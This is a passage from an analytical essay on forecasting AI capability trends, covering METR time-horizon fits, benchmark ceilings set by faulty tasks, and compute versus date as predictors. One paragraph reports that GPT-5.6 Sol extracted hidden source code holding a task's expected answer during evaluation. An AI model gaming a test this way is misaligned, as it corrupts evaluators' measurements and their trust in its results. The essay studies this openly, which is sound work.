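The scale on which errors are measured matters more. METR's line minimises squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon, while the sigmoid minimises them in minutes. The table of errors also scores both fits in minutes. A 30% error on GPT-2, whose horizon was 2 seconds, is 0.6 seconds. A 30% error on GPT-5 is 41 minutes, and its square is about 17 million times larger. Models from before 2024 therefore have little effect on the sigmoid. For example, take a logistic curve with a ceiling of 3.7 hours and a midpoint in June 2025 that passes through Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 29 minutes in October 2024. It gives GPT-2 a horizon of less than a thousandth of a second, which is a very large error in logarithms but an absolute error of only about 2 seconds.

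One result in the same table suggests that the errors are a poor guide to how well the curves fit. Ge and colleagues also tried their two-technology model with exponentials in place of sigmoids, and its error was 2,875, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. That model becomes a plain exponential when its reasoning term is set to zero, so it would have fit at least as well as METR's if both had been fitted by the same criterion. Its error was larger because Ge and colleagues estimated it from success rates on individual tasks and then scored it in minutes. They concede that the comparison "is not fair" for this reason.

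METR's exponential forecast was too low for the latest models, which is also a problem for the argument. Kwa and colleagues forecast a horizon of 167 working hours, or one month, for about mid-2029. Extrapolating back from there at one doubling per 207 days gives roughly 85 minutes for August 2025, when GPT-5 reached 137 minutes. That miss alone would account for about half of METR's squared error. A curve that fits better because it rises faster is weak evidence of a slowdown.

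On a logarithmic scale, GPT-2 has as much influence on the fitted line as GPT-5, so the line is slow to reflect changes in the pace of progress. Kwa and colleagues had noticed that o3 was significantly above their trend, and that models from 2024 alone implied a doubling time of 143 days.

### The models that came next

The table compares METR's later measurements with two exponential trends. One is the 207-day trend, calculated backward from the mid-2029 forecast. The other starts from o3's 110-minute time horizon and doubles every 143 days. All values are in hours, and each trend value is for the date METR published the corresponding measurement.

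| Model | Published | Measured horizon | 95% interval | 207-day trend | 143-day trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 December 2025 | 4.8 | 1.8 to 20.4 | 2.2 | 6.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 February 2026 | 12.0 | 5.3 to 66 | 2.7 | 8.2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 8 May 2026 | At least 16 | Outside the reliable range | 3.6 | 12.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June 2026 | 11.3 | 5 to 40 | 4.2 | 15.2 |

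METR published the Opus 4.5 result seven weeks before the preprint appeared, but the preprint's list of 15 models ends just before Opus 4.5. Including its horizon of almost 5 hours would have raised the fitted ceiling. That result alone would not have refuted the sigmoid, since its interval extends down to 1.8 hours.

Opus 4.6 is much harder to reconcile with the fit. METR first estimated its time horizon at about 14.5 hours, then lowered this to 12 in March after correcting a modelling mistake. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Even the lower end is about as high as the sigmoid's ceiling could be. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March she considered her forecasts much too conservative.

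In a research note, METR (2026) computed time horizons in many other ways, which helps show whether the 12 hours is an artefact of its method. Alternative success curves lowered recent horizons by up to 35%, and leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered Opus 4.6's to 7.2 hours. Noise in the human task times could justify a reduction of anywhere from 0 to 60%. Only a correction near 60% would put Opus 4.6 below 5.3 hours, and it would still be above the more likely ceiling of 3.7 hours.

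The single sigmoid failed its first real test. METR's 207-day line did no better, since both curves predicted roughly 3 hours for February 2026. The faster exponential falls within all three intervals in the table. It is based on a handful of models, but Kwa and colleagues published its doubling time before any of these results existed.

These results don't test the plateau in the two-technology model. Ge and colleagues report that the model's projections stay close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, which is after the last measurement in the table. In February the model's projection was too low for the same reason that METR's line was.

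### Where the task suite ran out

METR has warned on its page since 8 May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The enlarged suite has 228 tasks, but few are very long and none exceeds 30 hours. The early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* places at the upper end of what the suite can measure. The time horizon has no upper limit, but if a model solves most of the longest tasks, its success curve crosses 50% near or beyond the end of the data, so its horizon is itself an extrapolation.

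Near that limit, better performance can lower the estimated horizon. In a research note, METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if the model had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, which is better than it really did. The horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The perfect record on short tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated time horizon depended mostly on how the evaluators treated cheating. METR (2026) reports that the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer to a task. Counting such attempts as failures gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours, counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours, and discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these numbers robust, so the drop from Mythos Preview to GPT-5.6 Sol is not evidence of a plateau.

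The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human task times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

In November 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement. For example, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Continued growth in November is evidence against a plateau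 soon after June 2026, at least for tasks that a program can score.

### Alexander's criticism

In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander gave the paper first place in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame". The runners-up were official forecasts that repeatedly predicted that solar power would stop growing and birth rates would stop falling. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Alexander, 2026), he accepts that every exponential must flatten eventually, as air speed records did, but objects that people keep placing the bend at the moment of their own analysis. Early logistic fits do tend to put the midpoint near the present, even when the analyst isn't hoping for that result.

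The criticism of the curve is fair. But Alexander presents the curve as the authors' prediction of the likely path and omits that they disclaimed any rigorous forecast. Their abstract makes this reading easy, since it supports "an inflection point in the near future". Their point about fragility has held up rather well, given how far METR's original line also missed.

Alexander thinks the best forecasts come from understanding what drives a trend, such as data centre construction and algorithmic progress. For someone who doesn't understand those drivers, he proposes defaulting to Lindy's Law, by which a trend will last about as long again as it already has. If the present is equally likely to be at any point in the trend's life, a trend that has lasted *a* years has a probability of *r*/(*a* + *r*) of ending within another *r* years. Dating the trend from 2019 gives *a* = 7, so the median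 remaining life is seven years, and the chance of an end within two years is 2/9, or 22%, as he calculates.

The answer depends heavily on the starting date. As Alexander words it, time is counted from the last change in the trend, and METR's data suggest that growth sped up in 2024. Counting from then makes *a* equal to about 2 and raises the chance of another change within two years to 50%. That change could also be a further acceleration.

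The rule's forecast also depends on which quantity the forecaster claims to know nothing about, and ignorance alone cannot settle which quantity is the right default. Applying the rule to time gives seven more years of the trend, which would multiply the horizon by about 4,000 at one doubling every seven months. If the rule is applied to the level instead, the median estimate for the ceiling is twice the current value, close to what the sigmoid fit gave.

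## Setting the ceiling from outside the data

No model can score above 100% on a benchmark marked in percent, so a forecaster can fix the curve's ceiling at 100% instead of estimating it. Early scores constrain the ceiling less than they constrain the curve's other parameters. Most S-curves have no limit known in advance. For example, nobody knew how many people Covid-19 would infect, and METR's time horizon has no maximum.

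The reachable ceiling may still be lower, because some tasks are wrong, ambiguous or impossible. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two examples. The tests for one task import a function named "get_annotation", which the issue never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. Another task comes from a code change that resolved three issues. The task description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three.

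### From an audit to a ceiling

If auditors conclude that no model can pass a share e of the tasks, the ceiling is 1 − e, and a model that scores s has solved s/(1 − e) of the valid tasks. Epoch AI rescales scores this way before combining benchmarks into the ECI. It puts the error rate of the first version of FrontierMath at 43% in Tiers 1–3 (undergraduate to advanced graduate level) and 40% in Tier 4 (research mathematics). The ceilings are therefore 57% and 60%, and a raw score of 40% on Tiers 1–3 becomes 70%.

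Rescaling can move a benchmark a long way along its curve. A raw score of 50% on Tiers 1–3 corresponds to solving 88% of the valid problems, which is well past the midpoint. At the invented benchmark's steepness of 1.28 per year, rising from 50% to 88% of the ceiling takes about a year and a half.

Forecasters learned of these errors late. FrontierMath dates from November 2024, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* did not announce until May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the second version, released that June, corrected 123 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and removed 5. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored about 88% on the corrected Tier 4. A model that solved 88% of the valid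 problems in the old version would have scored only about 53%, and a forecaster who assumed a ceiling of 100% would have thought it was about halfway to the maximum score.

Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Epoch AI), estimated an error rate of 5–10% for SWE-bench Verified, which implies a ceiling of 90–95%. They found 85 tasks (17%) that none of the five best submissions on the leaderboard had solved, read 40 of them, and judged 14 invalid. If the same proportion holds for all 85, about 6% of the benchmark is invalid. Extending it to tasks that only one or two submissions had solved gives 10%. They deliberately judged strictly, and think a looser standard would give a figure closer to 5%.

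The 6% comes from a sample of only 40 tasks, 14 of them invalid, so sampling error alone makes it compatible with anything from about 4% to 9%.

Two later audits reached different conclusions. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers of the original software projects reviewed 31 patches for 27 issues. They found one issue (3.7%) where the automatic tests had rejected a valid patch. With so few issues, the true rate could be anywhere from near zero to almost 20%.

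OpenAI looked at many more tasks and found many more errors. It had at least six software engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of them, or 59.4%. This percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had picked the tasks that gave o3 trouble. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If all 82 were impossible, the ceiling would be at most 83.6%.

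### Faulty tasks that models pass anyway

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, according to a comment on the forum post *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had scored 80.8%. Even if Mythos Preview solved all 418 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers did not fault, it must also have passed about 51 of the 82 they did fault.

A model can pass a faulty task from memory, since the issues and their fixes are public and can appear in training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require an "edit_only" parameter, which the task description does not specify. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django, the software in question, added the parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI also got models from three companies to reproduce original fixes or details of the task descriptions.

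Memory may not explain the whole score. *Section 6*, a summary of part of Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, notes that the SWE-bench results held up however strictly Anthropic filtered for memorisation. This is evidence against wholesale copying of fixes, but weaker evidence against the kind of help that GPT-5.2 had, since remembering one parameter name may leave little trace in the code. A capable model can also guess what the tests require from the conventions of the surrounding code, and the reviewers may have faulted some tasks that are merely hard.

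A better formula for the ceiling therefore includes the chance q that a top model passes a faulty task:

L = 1 − e · (1 − q)

With e = 16.4%, the ceiling is 83.6% if q = 0 and 93.9% if q = 63%. An audit gives an estimate of e but not of q. Because q can rise as models see more of the benchmark in training, the ceiling can rise even if the tasks don't change.

Faulty tasks can also be too easy, as some are in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder coding benchmark with 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, based on an automated pipeline that found 200 and human reviewers who found 249. That suggests a ceiling near 70%, but the best model had already scored 80.3%. Some of the broken tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix passes, which inflates scores without lowering the ceiling. The human reviewers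 put 9.4% of the benchmark mainly in this category. Leaving those tasks out of e raises the ceiling to about 75%. That is still below the best score, so models must also pass some of the tasks with unfair tests.

An audit should therefore count tasks that reject good answers separately from tasks that accept bad ones, and include only the tasks that reject good answers in e. For FrontierMath, q is probably close to zero, because a model has to match a specific wrong answer to an unpublished problem. A ceiling of 57% is more believable for FrontierMath than 83.6% is for SWE-bench Verified.

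### Fits that levelled off below 80%

An analyst on an internet forum tried to estimate the share of impossible tasks from the scores themselves. He fitted logistic and cumulative normal curves, both S-shaped, to four rankings of SWE-bench Verified scores and let the data determine the ceiling. Every fit levelled off below 80%.

He considered two explanations for the low fitted ceilings. They might reflect the benchmark's "irreducible error", in which case more than a fifth of the tasks were invalid. Or progress might be slowing, and the slowdown had made the fitted ceilings too low. He preferred the second explanation because he thought an error rate above 20% was clearly too high.

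The best score had reached 80.9% by February 2026, and Mythos Preview later reached 93.9%, so the fitted ceilings were too low. Free fits to an unfinished curve tend to flatten too early even when progress is steady, so the low ceilings don't necessarily mean that progress had slowed.

The analyst could have ruled out a ceiling below 80% without waiting for better models. Of the benchmark's 500 tasks, Brand and Denain found 85 that none of the top five submissions had solved. At least one of the five had solved each of the other 415, so a model that combined their successes would have scored 83%. The share of tasks that at least one model has solved is a lower bound on the ceiling, and anyone with task-by-task results can calculate it.

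The analyst could not have chosen between the two readings from the scores alone, because whether progress looks slow depends on the ceiling. OpenAI notes that the record rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before its audit. With a ceiling of 100%, the logit rose by 0.35 in that time, or 0.7 a year, which looks like a slowdown. With a ceiling of 83.6%, the same scores are 90% and 97% of the maximum, and the logit rose by 2.5 a year, which looks like rapid progress toward the ceiling.

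### RE-Bench, whose maximum is unknown

RE-Bench has no natural upper limit. Its tasks include making a program run faster, and the score measures how much the result improves. A score of 1 matches an expert's reference solution, but a better solution scores higher. The median human score was 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight, according to AI 2027. Claude 3.7 Sonnet held the record in early 2025 with a score of about 0.6, using a scaffold that makes several attempts and keeps the best.

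The benchmark's creators estimated a maximum for each task, and the average of these estimates is 1.67. Three groups of forecasters started from this information and chose different ceilings:

- Pimpale and colleagues used 1.67. They forecast a score of 0.73 in January 2026 and a score of 1 around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033.
- Epoch AI used 1.5, the low end of the estimated maximum, and counted that score as 100%.
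- AI 2027 drew the ceiling from a bell curve centred on 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.25. It defined saturation as a score of 1.5, roughly the level of the best human on each task, and the fit put this in 2026.

A score of 0.6 is 40% of the way to Epoch AI's ceiling but 30% of the way to the middle of AI 2027's range. Epoch AI argues that the choice of ceiling has little effect on the extrapolation because the benchmark is not yet near saturation. AI 2027 reports that changing the ceiling by 0.25 moves the saturation date by about half a year.

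An invented example shows when each statement holds. Suppose the fitted curve is now at 0.6 and rising by 0.3 a year. Each row of the table describes the logistic curve with that value and slope but a different ceiling.

| Ceiling | Years until a score of 1.0 | Years until a score of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.75 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| 1.67 | 1.3 | 3.5 |
| 1.55 | 1.3 | 4.7 |
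| 1.5 | 1.3 | Never |

Epoch AI's argument works for a target score of 1.0, where the ceiling changes the predicted date by about two months, but not for a target near the ceiling, however early the forecaster makes the prediction. The ceiling's effect depends on how close both the target and the data are to it.

In this example, lowering the ceiling from 2.0 to 1.75 delays saturation by half a year, which agrees with AI 2027's figure. If the ceiling is lowered further, to 1.5, the curve never reaches saturation. The half-year rule therefore holds only in the range that the forecasters tried, and in December 2025 they added the words "within this range" to the sentence that states it.

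### The dispute over the AI 2027 fit

A computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym criticised this part of the forecast at length. He fitted a simple logistic curve to the same RE-Bench scores with the ceiling left free, and the fitted curve put the scores close to their maximum already. He did not believe this result. He argued that the data could not determine the ceiling, so the forecasters had guessed it. He also objected that their test of the guess was too easy, because every ceiling they tried was well above the saturation score of 1.5, and a curve with a ceiling of 1.4 would never reach that score.

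He also objected that the final simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen by judgement instead of dates from the fit. AI 2027 does list these dates separately. Eli Lifland and the forecasting group FutureSearch gave an 80% interval from September 2025 to January 2031, and Nikola Jurkovic gave one from August 2025 to November 2026. One stated reason for departing from the fit was that METR had reported no new record in the first quarter of 2025.

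The forecasters replied that it was reasonable to set the ceiling at what they thought was the maximum achievable performance. The free fit levelled off at about 0.5, although reference solutions score 1.0, so they saw no reason to give it weight. They accepted that their ceiling was a guess, but thought it was better than no fit. They also defended adjusting the dates by judgement, but agreed that they should have made the adjustment clearer.

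The forecasters are right about the free fit, because an expert solution that scores 1.0 proves that the ceiling is at least 1.0, and no curve through a handful of lower scores can outweigh that. But the critic is right that the range matters. The forecasters cite 1.67 as the average estimated maximum but centre their distribution on 2.0, which leaves only a 2% chance that the ceiling is below 1.5. Had they centred it on 1.67 with the same standard deviation, about a quarter of their draws would have been below 1.5, and in those the benchmark would never saturate. The forecast of saturation in 2026 therefore depended on that choice more than the half-year figure suggests. The effect on the forecast for superhuman coders was smaller, because the simulation used the judgemental dates.

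### Choosing a ceiling in practice

Fixing the ceiling at a single value is the simplest option. It suits a benchmark whose errors were recently corrected, such as the second version of FrontierMath, and any target score well below the lowest plausible ceiling. The forecaster should state the value and the reason for it, because the interval around the forecast won't include any uncertainty about the ceiling.

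When the audits disagree, a prior represents the uncertainty about the ceiling better than a single value does. For SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025, a sensible prior would have run from 83%, the share of tasks that the top five submissions had solved between them, to 100%, with most of the probability between 90% and 95%. A normal distribution is a poor choice unless the forecaster cuts it off at both ends, since it otherwise gives some probability to ceilings below 83% and above 100%. The forecaster draws a ceiling from the prior, fits the steepness and midpoint, records the forecast, and repeats this many times.

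The resulting interval must also account for the other sources of error. The 80% interval that AI 2027 drew around its RE-Bench curve reflected only uncertainty about the ceiling, and the forecasters warned that it did not represent their overall uncertainty.

Separate forecasts for several ceilings are more useful to readers who disagree about the ceiling. The next table gives these forecasts for the invented benchmark, using regression on the logits of its five scores. The ceilings of 90% and 95% correspond to the estimated error rates for SWE-bench Verified, and 57% corresponds to the first version of FrontierMath.

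| Ceiling | Score at year 3 | Score at year 5 | Reaches 50% | Reaches 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 71% | 97% | Year 2.3 | Year 3.7 |
| 95% | 69% | 92% | Year 2.3 | Year 3.9 |
| 90% | 67% | 88% | Year 2.3 | Year 4.3 |
| 57% | 52% | 57% | Year 2.8 | Never |

An error rate of 5–10% barely changes the date of a 50% score, but it delays a score of 85% by up to eight months. An error rate of 43% changes every column. A forecaster who can make only one check on a new benchmark should therefore look for gross errors by having experts read a few dozen of the tasks that every model fails.

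## Date, compute or a capability index as the predictor

Once the ceiling is fixed, the forecaster still has to estimate the steepness and midpoint, and both depend on which variable is on the horizontal axis. The usual choice is the release date. The main alternatives are each model's training compute and an index of its general capability. All three give similar forecasts for the best models as long as the pace and causes of AI progress stay the same, but the forecasts diverge if either changes.

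### What each predictor contains

The release date is exact and available for every model. It is a combined proxy for growth in compute, better algorithms and better elicitation.

Using training compute as the predictor isolates one of these causes, which companies plan years ahead. But developers don't disclose it for most frontier models, so outsiders have to estimate it. In the worked example below, a threefold error in a model's compute can change a forecast from 50% to 71%. Random errors in the estimates also make the fitted slope too shallow.

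Compute also omits post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems after it has learned to predict text. Zhang and colleagues recorded only the pre-training compute of the base model, so all models built on the same base have the same value, however much their scores differ. Base models scored close to the best post-trained ones on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, but well below them on hard mathematics and instruction following. Training compute also excludes the computation that a reasoning model uses while answering.

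The usual estimate of training compute is 6 · N · D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. For any amount of compute, some balance between N and D gives the best performance. Developers often train small models on far more text than that balance requires, because small models cost less to run. These models perform worse than a model trained with the same compute at the best balance.

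"Scaled" compute corrects for this. It is the compute that a model with the best balance would have needed to perform equally well. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculated it from the Chinchilla scaling law, which predicts a model's loss (its average error in predicting the next token). The part of the loss that training can remove is approximately

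406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens uses 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, and the formula gives it a reducible loss of 0.259. The most compute-efficient balance of parameters and tokens, 26 billion and 2.3 trillion, reaches the same loss with 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP. The first model's scaled compute is therefore half its raw compute.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the adjustment on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose time horizons they mostly inferred from benchmark scores. They fitted lines with a shared slope to log horizon against log compute. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation within each series with raw compute and 94.9% with scaled compute.

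A capability index such as the ECI measures the combined effect of all these causes on other benchmarks. It requires no compute data, and it reflects post-training and longer reasoning. But the forecaster must first predict the index's future values, usually from the date.

### One benchmark fitted two ways

Suppose that the best model's score y depends on its compute C and its release date t:

logit(y) = a + b · log₁₀(C) + h · t

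Here b is the gain from ten times more compute at a fixed date, and h is the yearly gain from everything else at fixed compute. Suppose also that the compute of the best models grows steadily, so that log₁₀(C) = c + g · t. Substituting this into the first equation gives

logit(y) = (a + b · c) + (b · g + h) · t

A date fit therefore has a slope of bg + h. For a compute fit, the forecaster replaces t with (log₁₀(C) − c)/g, which gives a slope of b + h/g. This is larger than b because the forecaster also credits compute with the other progress that happened as compute grew.

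If b = 1, h = 0.6 and g = 0.65, compute grows about 4.5-fold a year. The date fit has a slope of 1.25 per year, and the compute fit has a slope of 1.92 per tenfold increase. A score of 10% has a logit of −2.20. Over three years on trend, both fits add 3.75 to the logit, which brings it to 1.55 and the score to 83%. No backtest on these frontier models could distinguish the two fits, because they are the same line with the horizontal axis in different units.

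If compute growth falls to twofold a year just after the forecast, log₁₀(C) rises by only 0.30 a year. The true logit then gains 3 × (0.30 + 0.6) = 2.70, and the score reaches 62%. The date fit still gives 83%. A forecaster who foresees the slowdown and uses the compute fit multiplies the total rise in log₁₀(C), 0.90, by the fitted slope, 1.92, which gives a gain of 1.74 and a score of 39%. The table adds two other cases.

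| Later growth in compute | True score after three years | Date fit | Compute fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold a year, as before | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| Twofold a year | 62% | 83% | 39% |
| None | 40% | 83% | 10% |
| Tenfold a year | 93% | 83% | 97% |

If compute growth falls from g to g′, the date fit overestimates yearly progress by b · (g − g′) logits, and the compute fit underestimates it by (h/g) · (g − g′) logits. The compute fit is therefore more accurate than the date fit if compute caused more than half of past progress, and less accurate if it caused less than half. In the example, the shares are almost equal, at 52% and 48%, so averaging the two forecasts on the logit scale gives 63%, very close to the true score.

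### Separating compute from other progress

A forecaster who knew b and h would not have to choose between the fits. However, a forecaster cannot separate b from h using frontier models alone, because later frontier models also use more compute. Separating the two requires models that used different amounts of compute but the same algorithms.

Ho and colleagues used three families of Meta's Llama models for this. Within a family, capability rose by an average of 0.168 units for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute, or 0.39 units for each tenfold increase in compute. They subtracted this effect from the capability of frontier models and found that the remainder grew by about 0.30 units a year. Compute growth of 4.5-fold a year adds 0.25 units, so the two parts together match the total growth of 0.55 units a year they measured. The split in real progress was therefore about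 as even as in the example.

If compute growth fell to twofold a year, these estimates would imply total growth of 0.41 units a year, a quarter less than before. Using each Llama family's own central estimates gives 0.40 to 0.48 units a year. The uncertainty is much wider than that range, because the yearly gain at fixed compute could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 units.

This calculation assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same pace with less compute. Whitfill and colleagues instead assume that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, limited only by the supply of compute for experiments. In the long run, algorithmic progress then slows in proportion to compute. In the worked example, h would fall from 0.6 to 0.28, the true score after three years would be 39%, and the compute fit would be exactly right.

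Assumptions about compute growth matter for long forecasts. Using OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, Whitfill and colleagues forecast that the 50% time horizon will reach one month in 2033, whereas extending the old trend gives 2029.

Their evidence from the two model families suggests that more compute lengthens the time horizon at a steady rate when algorithms stay the same, but it does not show whether algorithms improve more slowly when compute grows more slowly. Their main model also leaves out researchers' labour, so it excludes the possibility of AI systems speeding up algorithmic research without more compute. If half of the other progress slowed with compute and half did not, the score in the example would be about 51%.

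The split also differs between benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues checked their S-curves against models from the following period. On four of six benchmarks, the share of models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of its target, so the score attainable with a given amount of compute hardly changed. On hard mathematics, that score kept rising. In the notation above, h was close to zero on the four benchmarks and clearly positive on mathematics. But most of the periods lasted only three months. An h of 0.6 a year would raise a score of 50% by less than 4 points in that time, which this check could easily miss.

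A second model in the same paper uses both size and date as predictors. For models with 13 billion parameters, the attainable score rose from 3% to 94% on the mathematics test between the earliest and latest dates, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Some of that rise probably came from compute, because developers can train a model of the same size on more text. The effect of size on the logit also grew, from 0.25 to 0.76 on mathematics and from zero to 0.47 on MMLU-Pro. A formula with constant b and h is therefore a simplification, even over a few years.

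### Extrapolations from GPT-3

Forecasters were fitting benchmark scores against compute well before they had many frontier models to compare. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (Finnveden, 2020) used OpenAI's results for eight sizes of GPT-3 on 11 categories of tasks. OpenAI had trained all eight on 300 billion tokens, which was an inefficient balance of model size and data for most of them, so Finnveden plotted scores against loss and used scaling laws to convert loss into the compute that an efficient developer would need. Scaled compute also corrects for this inefficiency.

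He corrected the scores for guessing, then fitted straight lines and logistic curves with a ceiling of 100%. He preferred the logistic curves as a median guess but thought they were more likely to be too low than too high, since the scores still looked linear.

Finnveden (2023), in *PaLM-2 and GPT-4 in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*, compared the trend with two later models. By then he had added Google's first PaLM model to the fit and switched to the Chinchilla scaling law. The switch alone made the forecasts more optimistic, because reaching the same loss takes less compute under the new law.

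OpenAI had published GPT-4's results on only four of the benchmarks he used. If training GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as Epoch AI estimated, its score was above the trend on ARC (school science questions), below it on WinoGrande (ambiguous pronouns) and DROP (reading and arithmetic), and roughly on it for HellaSwag (everyday events). Its average score was on the trend.

For PaLM 2, he had to rely on leaked figures and considered effective compute from 3.9 × 10²⁴ to 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a 3.6-fold range. The model was slightly above the trend at the low end of that range and slightly below it at the high end, so the comparison showed little more than that PaLM 2 was close to the trend.

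GPT-4's result seems to support the compute fit, but it is a little puzzling that GPT-4 did not score above the curve. The eight GPT-3 models shared the same algorithms, so a curve fitted to them has a slope of b and does not account for h. A model released almost three years later should have been above it. Finnveden had expected this too, and suggested that GPT-4 might have been slightly below trend after accounting for better algorithms and fine-tuning. Four nearly saturated benchmarks are a noisy test, and the Chinchilla conversion may already have included some of the algorithmic progress, since a better balance between model size and data was itself an improvement.

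### Going through an index

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found a way to make predictions for models whose compute is secret. They took the scores of 77 models from 21 families on standard benchmarks and calculated the principal components, which are weighted combinations of the scores chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together about 97%.

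Within a family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. Families differed in how much capability they got from the same compute, so fitting one compute curve to all of them works badly. But the relationship between the components and a further benchmark could be the same for all families. Ruan and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to that relationship using models weaker than GPT-3.5 and accurately predicted GPT-4's performance on agent tasks.

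This was a prediction from one set of benchmarks to another, made with GPT-4's other scores in hand. A forecast of a future model requires an additional step. The forecaster fits a straight line to the index S against the date, S = m + n · t, and a logistic curve to the benchmark against the index, logit(y) = u + v · S. Combining them gives

logit(y) = (u + v · m) + v · n · t

The result is still a logistic curve in time, with a steepness of v · n, but evaluators can fit each part to more data than a direct date fit allows. They can fit the line to years of results from other benchmarks, and the logistic curve to every model that has both an index value and a score, including models that never set a record. If a benchmark came out three months ago, its record series is too short for a date fit, but evaluators can estimate v by running twenty older models on it.

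A single capability index may be enough for much of the prediction. When Zhang and colleagues calculated principal components for their own models, the first three explained about 95% of the variation, but only the first rose clearly with compute.

### The backtest of six methods

Pimpale and colleagues compared direct and two-step forecasts on 38 models and six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. The benchmarks cover instruction following, two kinds of reasoning, hard mathematics, graduate-level science and general knowledge. The backtest used expanding windows, fitting each method to the earliest models, forecasting the next ones, adding those to the data, and repeating.

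Each method predicted the score from scaled compute or the release date, either directly or through an intermediate measure. The intermediate measure was the first principal component or the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The table gives the RMSE for frontier models, with scores from 0 to 1.

| Intermediate step | From compute | From date |
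|---|---|---|
| None (direct) | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| First principal component | 0.105 | 0.082 |
| Chatbot Arena Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |

The direct forecasts were nearly tied, as the derivation suggests they should be when both predictors rise steadily. The difference of 0.6 percentage points is too small to rank them, particularly because all six benchmarks tested the same models, so their errors are related.

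The intermediate step made more difference. Predicting from the date through the principal component cut the error by a third, probably because an average over several benchmarks is less affected by luck or specialisation than a single score. Predicting from compute through Elo produced by far the largest error, likely because post-training, which training compute doesn't include, strongly affects which answers people prefer.

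Across all models, not just those at the frontier, compute predicted scores much better than the date did, with an RMSE of 0.102 against 0.146. The ranking differs from the one at the frontier because developers release strong and weak models at the same time. On 18 September 2024, Alibaba released six sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, which Epoch AI gives ECI scores from 87 to 119. A date fit must predict the same score for all six, while a compute fit can predict a different score for each. At the frontier, the date already implies that a model is large, so knowing its compute adds little, and a compute fit ignores algorithmic progress.

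A record series consists of scores from frontier models, so the frontier results are the relevant ones for extending it. Compute is the better predictor for other questions, such as what score a developer with a tenth of the leading company's budget could reach.

Pimpale and colleagues used the date and Elo for their forecasts of agent benchmarks in 2026, although the principal component had the lowest error. Elo ratings are available for both open and closed models, while the leaderboard covers only open ones. The backtest is indirect evidence for those forecasts because it included none of the agent benchmarks.

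### Fitting all benchmarks together

Ho and colleagues estimate the capability index and the curves for all benchmarks at once, instead of choosing an index first. Their formula is score = σ(α(C − D)), where C now stands for capability rather than compute and D is the benchmark's difficulty. They fitted it by least squares to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These scores cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, but two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through a third model that shares a benchmark with each.

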